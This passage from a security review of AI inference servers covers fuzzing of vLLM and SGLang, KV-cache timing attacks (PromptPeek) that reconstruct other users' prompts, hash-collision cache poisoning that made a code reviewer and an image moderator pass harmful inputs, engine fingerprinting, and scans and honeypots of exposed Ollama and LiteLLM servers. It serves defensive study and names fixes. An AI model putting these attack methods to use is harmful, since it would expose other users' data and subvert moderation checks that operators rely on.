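The remaining check is for wrong answers. GRIEF replays the suspect trace with the engine set to pick the most likely token every time, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Answers can still differ because computers round their results, and a tiny difference in rounding can decide between two almost equally likely tokens. GRIEF therefore measures how close the tokens' probabilities were, using log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, where 0 means certain and more negative numbers mean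 less likely.

The rule starts at the first token where the original answer and the replay differ. GRIEF takes the replay's log-probabilities at that point and computes

Δ = L(replay's token) − L(original token).

It classifies the difference as a near-tie if the original token is among the N most likely and Δ is below a tolerance ε, and as a confirmed fault otherwise.

This example applies the rule to invented numbers, with N = 5 and ε = 0.5. Suppose the insurance company's assistant first wrote that there were "about" forty storm claims, and the replay wrote "roughly". In the replay, "roughly" has a log-probability of −0.69 and "about" has −0.80, or probabilities of about 50% and 45%. Δ is 0.11, and GRIEF dismisses the case. Now suppose the original answer gave the total as 63 and the replay gave 87, with log-probabilities of −6.91 for 63 and −0.02 for 87. Δ is 6.89, which means 87 was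 about 980 times as likely as 63 in the replay. Rounding probably doesn't explain a gap that large, and GRIEF confirms a fault.

Only the first difference between two outputs counts, because after it the model is continuing two different texts, which can drift far apart. A shocking difference at the end of an answer therefore proves little if the outputs first split where two candidate tokens were nearly tied. This matters for GRIEF's most serious finding.

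### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They report 15 flaws. The engines' developers have confirmed 10 of them, and two have CVE numbers. The paper's table of flaws by class adds up to only 13, although its confirmed flaws add up to 10.

| Class of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
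| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The researchers withheld the exact triggers because many servers may still be vulnerable. This was responsible, but it means outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. Most of the tests ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The researchers consider the small model a strength because it kept the GPU far below its limits, so the failures must come from the software. This seems right for crashes but is less clear for slowdowns. A small model makes each GPU step very short, so delays elsewhere in the server take up a larger share of the total time than they would with a large model.

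### Wrong answers on a shared server

The researchers say one of the isolation failures, in vLLM's cache, let one request disturb another user's answer. They tested it with the larger Qwen3-8B and school maths problems, which have known answers. They ran each problem alone, then alongside a normal request, then alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw, ten times in each condition.

The server didn't crash in the attack condition, and its answers read well, but some were wrong. One problem asked how many baby outfits a woman had after receiving 24, then twice as many, then 15 more. The model answered 87 when it ran alone and 63 in all ten attack runs, leaving out the first 24. In another case, the model reached the right answer of 20 but kept reconsidering it until it hit its length limit. The grading program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer, so the grader was partly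 responsible for that error.

The attacker could not choose the new content. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, each affected victim got the same corrupted answer, bit for bit. They conclude that the trigger disrupts the server's state without passing on any of its text. An attacker could spoil the insurance company's letters this way, but couldn't control their content or read them.

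In April 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141* attributed the flaw to memory that vLLM used before setting its contents, and recommended a patch. In August, VulDB, the vulnerability database that had assigned the CVE number, marked the flaw as disputed. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the proposed patch did not fix the problem. The same record quotes a third party who attributes the problem to normal batching. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and the GPU may then use different arithmetic routines, which round the results differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the flaw as disputed in late October, with a severity of 2.9 out of 10.

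The published evidence doesn't settle whether the wrong answers came from a real fault or from rounding. The evidence for a fault is that answers stayed correct when a normal request ran alongside, and that the developers confirmed the seven isolation flaws. But three different triggers produced identical errors, which fits rounding rather well. If victims had been reading remnants of the attacker's request, the errors should probably have differed. The two outfit answers also first differ in choosing between the synonyms "24 times 2" and "24 multiplied by 2", where a near-tie is quite likely. Even the ten identical wrong answers could come from rounding if the same schedule produced the same batches each time.

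A more direct test would be to turn on vLLM's setting that makes its output independent of how it groups requests. If the errors vanished, that would be strong evidence that rounding caused them. Without the setting, users would still get wrong answers because of who else was on the server, but operators would be dealing with an accuracy problem, not a flaw in the isolation between customers.

### One client that starves the others

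Zhao and colleagues measured a severe slowdown in vLLM when one client repeatedly sent the same valid request, never with more than one in progress. Eight other clients were sending ordinary requests to the same server. In the baseline period, those eight completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. That median understates the slowdown, because none of their other requests received a first token until the attack stopped. Service then returned to normal, with a median wait of 12.2 milliseconds.

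The attacker's request created extra work for the main processor at every step, and the operating system kept suspending the single loop that drives vLLM's engine for all users. The GPU sat idle for part of the time, so a long queue for it wasn't the cause. Schedulers inside the engine that share out GPU time fairly can't help while the loop isn't running. Limiting each customer's simultaneous requests wouldn't help either, since the attacker needed only one. The engine reported no error, so an operator who watches only for crashes would see a healthy server.

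SGLang failed more abruptly, with a crash that GRIEF found in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 attempts. The trace that caused it contained 53 valid events. They filled the cache while requests for the base model and two adapters arrived at nearly the same time, and the scheduler's record of which adapters the engine had loaded became wrong. The scheduler then built an impossible batch, and the server shut itself down. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The logs just before the crash show normal work and successful answers because the requests that cause it arrive some time earlier.

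The attacker in these tests has only a normal account, can't pick a victim and can't see inside the server. Any customer of a shared service could be in that position. Whether a commercial provider would fail in the same way depends on its rate limits, its monitoring and how many machines share the load, none of which the researchers tested. Still, the search for flaws took little effort. A patient attacker with a rented GPU could run a similar one, and no public scanner would check for the flaws it found.

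### Reading prompts through a shared cache

A cache can leak information even if it has no bugs. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that an engine computes the key for a cached block from the text alone, regardless of who sent it. If a request runs unusually fast, someone has probably sent the same opening text recently. A leak through a by-product like speed is called a side channel. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* that they could infer confidential system prompts and other users' requests from differences in response time.

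Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the effect to reconstruct whole prompts. Their attack, PromptPeek, uses the order of the answers rather than their speed. SGLang's scheduler, as they configured it, first served the waiting requests that shared the longest opening with something in the cache. A local model proposes likely candidates for the next token of a victim's prompt, and the attacker sends these guesses among filler requests. A correct guess matches one more token of the cached text, so it is served before the wrong ones. The attacker adds that token and repeats the process.

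The researchers ran PromptPeek on SGLang with Llama2-13B and one A100 GPU. Counting partial recoveries as successes, they report average success rates of 99% for recovering the user's input when the attacker knows the prompt's template, 98% for recovering a template, and 95% with no prior knowledge. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 short, formulaic instructions. It did less well on 180 prompts sold on a commercial marketplace, which had odd layouts and typing errors. The reported success rate for these was 87%, but the attack recovered only 56 in full, parts of 102, and nothing useful from 22.

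The number of guesses needed also varies widely. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses when the attacker knew part of the prompt, but a rare word can stop the attack. The first token of "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without any background knowledge and 24 with it. Recovering a user's sex, age, weight and height took 60 guesses when the attacker knew the health template they were typed into. These counts exclude filler requests. Each round of guesses needs more than 16 fillers, the server's batch limit, on each side of it. These tests tried one guess per round, so the total number of requests was probably over thirty times higher.

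Those cost tests also favored the attacker because there was only one victim on the server. In a separate test, PromptPeek still recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 users. With more users, it recovered shorter and shorter pieces because new requests pushed the victim's text out of the cache. At the rate the researchers assumed, 200 users together send less than one request a second. The researchers did not test public clouds, where the attacker's request may land on a different GPU from the victim's. This type of attack needs a cache that keeps entries for a long time, a visible difference between a cache hit and a miss, and freedom to send many requests, so a provider can stop it by removing any one of these.

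Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in November, in *Where the Savings Go*, that cache hits can be detected even when they are disguised, for instance by delaying a fast answer until it looks like a slow one. When an engine skips work for one request, it reaches the requests queued behind it sooner. On an idle vLLM server, a hit on 1,024 tokens let all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect a disguised hit by timing its own requests further back in the queue.

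This attack is narrower than PromptPeek because it tests only whether anyone has recently sent an exact text. The researchers score it by its advantage, the chance that the attacker identifies a text as cached when it is, minus the chance that the attacker does so when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. In tests that replayed a recorded production workload on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity, a single probe scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attack still scored 0.96 to 0.99 against defences that hide only the cache hit itself. Random delays worked as a defence only when they averaged nine to sixteen times the time the cache saved, up to 4.9 seconds per answer, which would defeat the purpose of the cache.

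The attacker's reading works only if no other user's request arrives during a window of about 22 milliseconds at best on the GPU tested. If other users' requests arrive at random at an average of λ per second, the chance of a clear window is e^(−0.022λ), or about 80% at 10 requests per second and 33% at 50. But an attacker can wait for a quiet moment, since providers keep cached text for five minutes to 24 hours.

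Stopping unrelated users from sharing cache entries does work. vLLM can mix a secret value, called a salt, into the cache key, so that customers with different salts never match each other's entries. Commercial providers already limit sharing to one organisation, workspace or account. *CachePrune* (2026) notes that switching off sharing between users removes most of the gain from caching, and proposes sharing only the parts of a prompt that aren't sensitive. Sun and Xiao are sceptical of such compromises. They prove that if a user can benefit noticeably from text other people sent, the benefit reveals something about that text.

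The remaining risk is between users who share an account. Resellers often put many customers behind one account, and the provider can't tell them apart. The insurance company may also put its clerks behind one account. One clerk could then, in principle, test whether a colleague had recently submitted a particular document. The company knows who its clerks are, so it has to pass separate salts for them to the engine.

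### Planting false entries in a cache

*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could write to the cache that PromptPeek reads, so that the engine treats one text as if it were another. Unlike in the GRIEF tests, the attacker chooses what the victim gets.

The tested version of vLLM, 0.6.4, identified cached blocks by short codes called hashes. It computed them with Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but was not designed to stop someone from finding two texts with the same hash. Finding such a pair took about 30 minutes on two ordinary processor cores and cost about five cents. If the attacker's text reaches the cache first, a later request with the same hash gets the attacker's cached results, and the model behaves as if it had read the attacker's text.

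In one test, a model reviewing code for malicious packages flagged a suspicious file when it arrived on its own, but not when the researchers had first sent a harmless file with a matching hash. In another test, vLLM computed a picture's hash from its pixels and ignored its width and height. The researchers scrambled a photograph of a dog by changing only its stated dimensions. A moderation system meant to reject pictures of dogs approved the scrambled version, then approved the original because both had the same hash.

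The researchers also attacked GPTCache, a tool that stores complete answers and reuses them for similar questions, which lets an attacker plant answers that other users will receive. They planted misleading answers to questions about cancelling a subscription, and on average 66% of genuine customer questions then matched a planted entry. Preparing 500 planted questions cost about 75 cents.

To attack a shared system prompt, an attacker must find a collision, know the prompt, and insert the false entry while the real one is absent. This is difficult on a busy server, where constant use keeps the real entry in place. The researchers tested open-source software on their own machines and say little about closed services, whose hash functions outsiders do not know.

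The repairs need little computing time. A secret random number in the hash stops attackers from preparing collisions in advance, and Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that this raises the cost of an attack from cents to about $88 million. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 makes collisions practically impossible to find and adds 100 to 200 billionths of a second per token. vLLM added both as options and now includes a picture's dimensions in its hash. AIBrix, ByteDance's serving software, adopted the random number. GPTCache accepted a filter in which a second model checks each reused answer, which cut the hit rate of planted answers from 66% to 27%. SGLang and two other projects acknowledged the problems, and the work led to three CVE numbers.

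### Identifying an engine from its answers

An attacker who wants to exploit an engine's known flaws first has to know which engine is running. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, showed that a model's answers can reveal the engine, for the same reason that CVE-2026-7141 is in dispute. Computers round at each step, so the order of additions affects the result, and engines and GPUs use different orders. A sum that should equal 1 came out as 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Over billions of operations, these differences can change a word in the answer. Asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on one combination of software and hardware and 56% on another.

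The researchers built 30 systems from four engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six programs for computing attention (the central operation in language models), and three types of GPU. The systems ran models with three to seven billion parameters. The researchers sent each system prompts chosen to magnify small differences. Some asked the model to recall a string of rare characters or a number from a long text, others to answer yes or no, and others to repeat a sentence 100 times. A classifier then learned which patterns of answers went with which components.

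When the model always picked the most likely token, the classifier identified every component correctly with as few as 113 prompts. Identifying only the engine took about ten. Accuracy fell when the model picked tokens with some randomness, which most chatbots do and which is controlled by a setting called temperature.

| Component | Pure guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
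| Engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention program | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

These are averages over the three models, with each prompt sent 50 times. The perfect score at temperature 0 came from an easier test, in which the classifier only had to recognise 30 systems whose answers it had already seen. A test with a batch size it had never seen is closer to real use, and there it still identified the engine 90% to 99% of the time. When it was trained at one temperature and tested at another, it identified the engine only 38% to 49% of the time.

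An attacker would need to know the model and its system prompt and build a reference copy of every combination the target might be running. That is feasible for open-source software but close to impossible for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Adding noise to the answers would hide the fingerprint but make the answers less reliable. Limiting the number of prompts is simpler, though an attacker with several accounts can get around the limit.

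Fingerprinting is probably not worth the effort against a server that anyone can connect to, since each engine has its own set of web addresses and an attacker can try them to identify it. It would be more useful against an engine behind a gateway. The gateway blocks those addresses but passes valid prompts through, and the starvation attack on vLLM needed only a valid request.

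## Counts of known flaws and of exposed systems

Two of GRIEF's flaws have CVE numbers because researchers looked for bugs in software they had installed themselves. Many entries reach the CVE register this way, yet security companies cite its growth as evidence that attackers are interested in AI. The other large numbers in this field come from internet scans, which count servers that strangers can reach and, like the CVE totals, don't measure attacks.

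### A growing register of AI flaws

The largest count comes from TrendAI, a brand of Trend Micro. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVE entries and found 6,086 AI-related flaws disclosed from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,130 date from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. New CVE entries of all kinds rose by 17.9% over the same period.

| Category | Flaws, 2018–2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
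|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | +21.6% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | +52.2% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 419 to 756 |
| AI model security | 876 | +76.1% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | −11.4% |
| Agent software | 363 | 74 to 263 |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 26 to 52 |
| MCP servers | 102 | 0 to 95 |

A flaw can belong to several categories, so the rows add up to more than 6,086. Flaw counts grew fastest for agent software and MCP servers, from very small numbers. LLM tools and applications, which includes Langflow and vLLM, is the category closest to AI platforms as defined here, and its count grew by 80%.

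The researchers used a keyword filter to pick out candidates, then had a language model decide whether each one concerned AI and which categories it belonged to. They checked their figures by querying the database directly, which would catch arithmetic errors but not wrong labels. Some flaws in the MCP row seem to be mislabeled. Of its 102 flaws, 95 date from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven must date from 2023 or earlier, before Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. Seven errors hardly matter among six thousand entries, but the other categories could contain mistakes that are harder to spot because the dates alone don't reveal them.

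More than half of the flaws in the set are in GPU drivers, related software and hardware. Many of the same drivers also run video games. The GPU flaws mostly help someone who already has some access to a machine get more, and only 18% are rated high or critical in severity, compared with 45% of flaws in LLM tools. Leaving out the GPU flaws would make the growth steeper, because their number rose only a little faster than that of CVE entries in general.

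Only 664 of the 6,086 entries, about 11%, have a recorded flaw type. The most common, with 62 cases, is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in a visitor's browser. Code injection and unsafe deserialization come next. This ranking probably doesn't describe the whole set. Girnus and colleagues say that GPU flaws are mainly memory errors, but the only memory error among the ten most common recorded types is integer overflow, in tenth place. The entries with a recorded type must come disproportionately from web-facing software.

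The yearly totals also depend on who was looking for flaws. The count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and the TensorFlow audits described earlier account for around two hundred of the 2021 entries. TrendAI itself calls this jump artificial. Its table shows that growth in AI flaws slowed from 129% in 2024 to 35% in 2025 and that the number rated critical fell from 141 to 124, which is hard to reconcile with its description of 2025 as a year of "sustained acceleration". The total is still rising faster than the register as a whole, though.

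TrendAI forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 AI flaws for 2026, an increase of 670 to 1,470. One product could account for much of that increase. An article by the security company Intruder, published by The Hacker News (2026) in May, reported that ClawdBot, a popular self-hosted AI assistant, averaged 2.6 CVE entries a day. That rate would add about 950 entries over a full year, more than the whole increase at the low end of the forecast. The forecast could therefore come true largely because many people examined one program at once, as happened when the total jumped in 2021. A total compiled with different keywords would not be a fair test of the forecast either, because the keywords determine which flaws count as AI flaws.

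### Who files the entries

Girnus and colleagues conclude from the shift towards LLM tools that "attackers are following AI adoption into production". They may be right, but the count of CVE entries is weak evidence for it. An entry usually starts with a researcher who reports a flaw or a vendor who finds one, and bug bounties and contests such as Pwn2Own pay people to find flaws. The number of entries can rise because there are more products, more researchers, better tools for finding bugs or vendors who file more carefully. The 2021 jump, for instance, came without a wave of attacks.

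A flaw in Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a tool that reports how hard a machine's GPUs are working, is a typical case. The security company Lava found the flaw and Nvidia filed the entry. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) shows that exploitation was marked as "none" on the day of publication. By TrendAI's reasoning, an entry like this is a sign of attackers' interest, even though no attacker is known to have been involved. If an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, the register has no entry until someone else notices the flaw.

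The register also lists only some of the existing flaws. TrendAI examined 19,000 open-source repositories of MCP servers and found exploitable flaws in 4% to 20% of them (760 to 3,800 repositories), but it counted only 95 CVE entries for MCP servers in 2025. Most of the flaws had no entry, perhaps because few people use the affected programs.

Entries in the KEV catalog are more informative about attackers because they require evidence of exploitation. Censys (2026), a company that maps the internet, counted 18 CVE entries for Langflow from 2024 to 2026, four of them in the catalog. That share is high, since CISA lists well under 1% of all CVE entries. Langflow is an extreme case, but a table of AI flaws sorted by known exploitation would be more useful for answering TrendAI's question than the total is.

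### What a scan can measure

Some of the easiest ways into an AI platform never get a CVE entry because the vendor doesn't regard them as flaws. Ollama, for example, has no login of its own. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as running the gateway without an administrator's key. Researchers find these weaknesses by scanning, often starting from Shodan or Censys, search engines that try to connect to addresses across the internet and record the responses.

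A server is exposed if a stranger can connect to it. It is unauthenticated if it also carries out the stranger's requests without a login. It is vulnerable if its software contains a flaw that the stranger could use, and attacked if somebody has tried to use it. A scan measures exposure directly. To test for authentication, researchers have to send the server a request and see whether the request runs. They usually infer vulnerability from the version number, and to learn about attacks they need either traces on the server or sensors of their own.

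Lava's work on the Nvidia tool shows that far fewer systems can be at risk from a flaw than are exposed. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, where anyone could read the tool's output without a login. That output showed what hardware an organisation had and how heavily it was using it. Only hundreds of the servers were at risk from the flaw, which let an outsider crash the tool and possibly slow the AI work on the same machine. When Nvidia published the flaw, none of the servers were known to have been attacked through it.

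Researchers also have to decide how far to probe other people's machines. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys asked each MCP server to list its tools but never ran any of them. This is the right choice, but it means Censys knows which servers advertise a dangerous tool, not whether a stranger could use it. At the end of April 2026, it could reach 12,520 MCP services, and roughly 90 of them advertised a tool that runs commands. Eight days later it counted more than 21,000 services, though it seems unlikely that operators put thousands of new ones online in that time.

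### How many servers let strangers in

Intruder searched the public logs of certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections, for host names that suggested AI. It found more than two million hosts with about one million exposed services. The company then sent the single word "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model, as Marr describes in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*. Of more than 5,200 exposed Ollama servers, 1,652 answered without a login.

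The rates for other products were much lower than Ollama's, which was nearly a third. Intruder found 92 open servers among more than 2,650 running Flowise (about 3%), 25 among more than 300 running Langflow (about 8%), and 24 among more than 12,000 running Open WebUI, a chat interface for self-hosted models (about 0.2%). A single rate for all "AI infrastructure" would hide these differences, which probably have a lot to do with whether a product asks for a login when someone first installs it.

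Marr compares the Ollama result with a Cisco study from September 2025, which found 18% of servers open, and concludes that the problem is getting worse. The comparison is weak because Cisco took its servers from Shodan, while Intruder's sample contains only servers with a certificate and a descriptive name. The owner of such a server has already done some setup, and may have been more careful than average or more eager to let people in.

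In February 2026, Wiz tested for a different mistake by trying the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide on 3,074 LiteLLM gateways it had found through Shodan. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 294 of them accepted it. Of these, 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key. On the other 103, the operator had copied the example key and never changed it. In its own tests, Wiz used administrator access to obtain the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway. No source reports an attacker doing the same to a real company.

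These results also affect how to interpret severity scores. LiteLLM scored a code-execution flaw, CVE-2026-59821, at only 2.1 out of 10, reasoning that an attacker needs a highly privileged account. Wiz stressed that the flaw gives complete control inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM's reasoning is sound for a gateway with a proper key, but on nearly one in ten of the gateways Wiz tested, anyone who had read the setup guide already had that level of access.

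Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 LiteLLM servers. It believes most were honeypots or test systems, so the two scans don't show whether the problem grew. Censys reported at about the same time that LiteLLM's exposure had nearly doubled in nine months, though some of the increase may also be honeypots. Across 43 AI tools, Censys counted 294,000 exposed addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. One company's counts over time are better evidence of growth than a comparison of different companies' scans, but these counts cover only exposure.

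Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, or addresses where a service answers requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which is a login that the web server demands before it shows anything. The other 98% are not necessarily open to everyone, because many applications show a page first and ask for a password there. Open WebUI works this way, and Intruder found that almost no Open WebUI servers were open. If Mysterium VPN counted only HTTP gates, its figure mostly reflects which kind of login the endpoints use, not whether they have one.

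All these scans miss servers behind a company firewall, where the insurance company's gateway should be. The rates therefore cover only AI software that people put on the open internet, on purpose or by accident, and can't be applied to every company that runs it.

### Why the Ollama counts differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers usually range from 175,000 to 300,000, but some researchers find only 25,000. Most of the difference comes from how long each group of researchers counted.

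The lower of the two usual figures comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team at the security company SentinelOne. They recorded 175,108 different hosts over 293 days of scanning. This total includes every host that appeared at any time, and 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. Over half of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. Home IP addresses often change, so the total probably includes some machines several times.

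The project made 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If its scanners recorded each reachable host about once a day, roughly that many servers were online at any given time.

Other snapshots give similar counts. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a researcher writing as insecurestack found just over 25,000 servers on Shodan in April 2026. An analysis on longform.social compared Shodan with Censys on 11 May and found 25,000 to 30,000. insecurestack repeated a query from Cisco's study, which found only 1,139 servers in September 2025, and argues that better indexing can't explain a 22-fold rise. But SentinelLABS was already recording about 25,000 observations a day during 2025, so it seems that the servers were already online and Shodan's detection improved.

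Girnus and colleagues also used Shodan, from September to mid-December 2025, and found nearly 230,000 addresses that appeared to host Ollama at some point. About half, 113,000, gave the expected reply to a basic status request. The rest might have been decoys, misidentified software or servers that had since gone offline.

The highest figure, about 300,000, comes from *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory by the data-security company Cyera on the Ollama memory flaw described earlier. The advisory doesn't explain how Cyera counted. The figure can hardly be a count at a single point in time, because it exceeds what Censys found two months later for all 43 AI tools combined. The advisory also says that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, whereas SentinelLABS and TrendAI say an operator has to change a setting first.

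| Count by | When | What it includes | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | One Shodan query | 1,139 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | The same query | Over 25,000 |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | Shodan and Censys compared | 25,000–30,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | September to December 2025 | Confirmed at some point | Over 113,000 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | Seen at least once | 175,108 |
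| Girnus and colleagues | September to December 2025 | Seen at least once, many unconfirmed | Nearly 230,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | About 300,000 |

The relevant figure for an attacker who wants a machine to use right away is about 25,000. A running total, if adjusted for changing addresses, is more useful for estimating how many owners have ever exposed a system.

Many of the reachable servers are idle. In a sample of 254 in the European Union, insecurestack found that 8% to 12% had a model loaded at any given moment. But a stranger can still delete the models on an idle Ollama server, or create a new model with instructions of their choosing. Many servers are also out of date. TrendAI found that the average age of exposed servers closely matched the age of the software on them, which suggests that owners install Ollama once and never update it. Flaws fixed in newer versions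 remain on these servers, so an exposed Ollama server is quite likely to be vulnerable as well.

### From exposure to attack

Few scans look for evidence of a break-in. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes one that did. Researchers at Cybernews found 98 Open WebUI servers without a login, and attackers had already compromised 45 of them. The malware mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials. Another 33 servers had configuration conflicts and system errors, which attackers may or may not have caused, and only 11 appeared to be working normally.

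Very few Open WebUI servers lack a login, and attackers had got into nearly half of those without one. The sample is small and provides no evidence about servers with a login, but it suggests that low rates of exposure shouldn't reassure anyone whose own server is open. It is unknown how the attackers found these servers, and a generic scan for open web services could have turned them up as easily as a search for AI.

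A botnet called NadMesh shows more clearly how attackers choose targets. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one operator's control. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes an analysis by XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin. In July 2026 the botnet was finding targets by searching Shodan, the same search engine the researchers use, for AI products including Ollama, Langflow and Open WebUI. Its operator wanted cloud keys and credentials for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines, and also kept lists of the models found on each server.

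The operator's control panel listed 12,100 MCP services as exploitable. That is close to the 12,520 services that Censys could reach in April, about 90 of which advertised a tool for running commands. The operator, too, seems to have counted exposed servers as vulnerable. Other figures on the panel contradict one another, so its count of 3,811 stolen Amazon cloud keys is somewhat doubtful.

XLab also recorded the exploits that the botnet sent. About 30% targeted Docker's control interface and 22% targeted Jenkins, a tool for building software. Both kinds of attack are older than the current AI boom. Attempts to run commands through MCP servers made up less than 0.78%, the smallest share labeled on XLab's chart. NadMesh's operator picked targets because they run AI, which is the first sign of adversarial discovery, but most of the botnet's methods would work on any neglected server. The percentages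 depend on XLab's sensors, however. If few of them looked like MCP servers, the botnet would have had little reason to try the MCP attack.

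## What decoy servers recorded

The figures from any honeypot, including XLab's for NadMesh, depend on what its sensors look like. Since late 2025, about a dozen groups have put decoys imitating AI software online and published what strangers did to them. Unlike a scan, a decoy shows whether anyone connects, what they ask for and sometimes what they hoped to steal.

### How a decoy imitates an AI server

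Visitors to an AI server expect a model to answer them, but a real model is expensive to run and would give attackers what they came for. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy at the University of Luxembourg that has no model. It imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, by picking from prepared replies and changing small details each time. The decoy logs what each request was meant to do without carrying it out. The operating system also stops it from opening outgoing connections, so a visitor can't use it to attack someone else.

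A visitor can spot a decoy that sends stored answers by asking a question with a checkable answer, or by timing the reply, since a stored answer arrives in milliseconds and a real model takes seconds. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an Ollama decoy, built at the Technical University of Denmark, that was designed to pass both tests. The researchers timed a real Ollama server and copied its delays, including a wait of 52 to 54 seconds when a visitor asks for a model that isn't in memory. One version of the decoy could also do simple sums and repeat words, because visitors often asked for these.

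Visitors have also begun checking whether a real model is answering. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which an investigator made a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, pass for a powerful AI server by giving it 500 saved answers from a real model. By the third week, a tool called LLM-Scanner had begun sending simple abstract questions to check whether a live model was replying. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports a similar test on 14 decoys run by the fraud-detection company Vectoral. The most common question was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with new numbers each time so that a stored answer would fail.

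Wiz recorded the programs attackers started on its decoy, including cryptocurrency miners, so it seems to have given them more access than a decoy with only stored answers can. According to SC Media, the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its account on Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, in a file on GitHub. Attackers tried the key within minutes but began using it heavily only after about 40 days, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts. InferD also held planted keys, but nobody used one in eight weeks because Hammouchi and Lenzini hadn't put them anywhere thieves would look.

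### What counts as a session

Some studies count requests and others count sessions. Elzer and colleagues define a session as a series of requests from one address with the same client name that ends after 30 minutes without a new one. The client name is a label that software sends to identify itself. GreyNoise also counted sessions but didn't define the term in its summary.

Session counts depend heavily on how a session is defined. GreyNoise's Ollama decoys captured 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. The two addresses that probed for AI models produced 80,469 of them (88%) over eleven days, 49,955 from one and 30,514 from the other. Under the 30-minute rule, an address using one client name could start at most 48 sessions a day, so two addresses could produce no more than 1,056 in eleven days. GreyNoise counted about 76 times as many, so its sessions must be much shorter,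 perhaps single connections, unless the scanners kept changing their client names.

A session count is a poor guide to the number of attackers. In the study, 80,469 sessions may have come from one person with two rented servers. Without those sessions, the study would have about 11,000 in roughly three months. Counting addresses can also overstate the number of attackers, because one tool can use many addresses. Kaspersky reported that requests from LLM-Scanner came from seven cloud providers in eight countries.

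### Two scanners looking for models

The two addresses in GreyNoise's study tried models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and their messages were harmless. The most common was "hi". Many asked how many states there are in the United States, and a few asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The counts in GreyNoise's list of the most common messages add up to 88,570, which is more than the number of sessions from the two addresses, so either some sessions contained several messages or the list includes other visitors.

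Questions like these show which model is answering, because models handle them differently. The newsletter post *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* notes that the strawberry question was a popular test of whether a model was close to the state of the art, and the best models are expensive. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), GreyNoise's Bob Rudis suggests that brokers who sell access would value a list of working models. Didier Stevens, a volunteer at the security training organisation SANS Institute, had also seen the question about states. He thought the people scanning wanted open models "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them".

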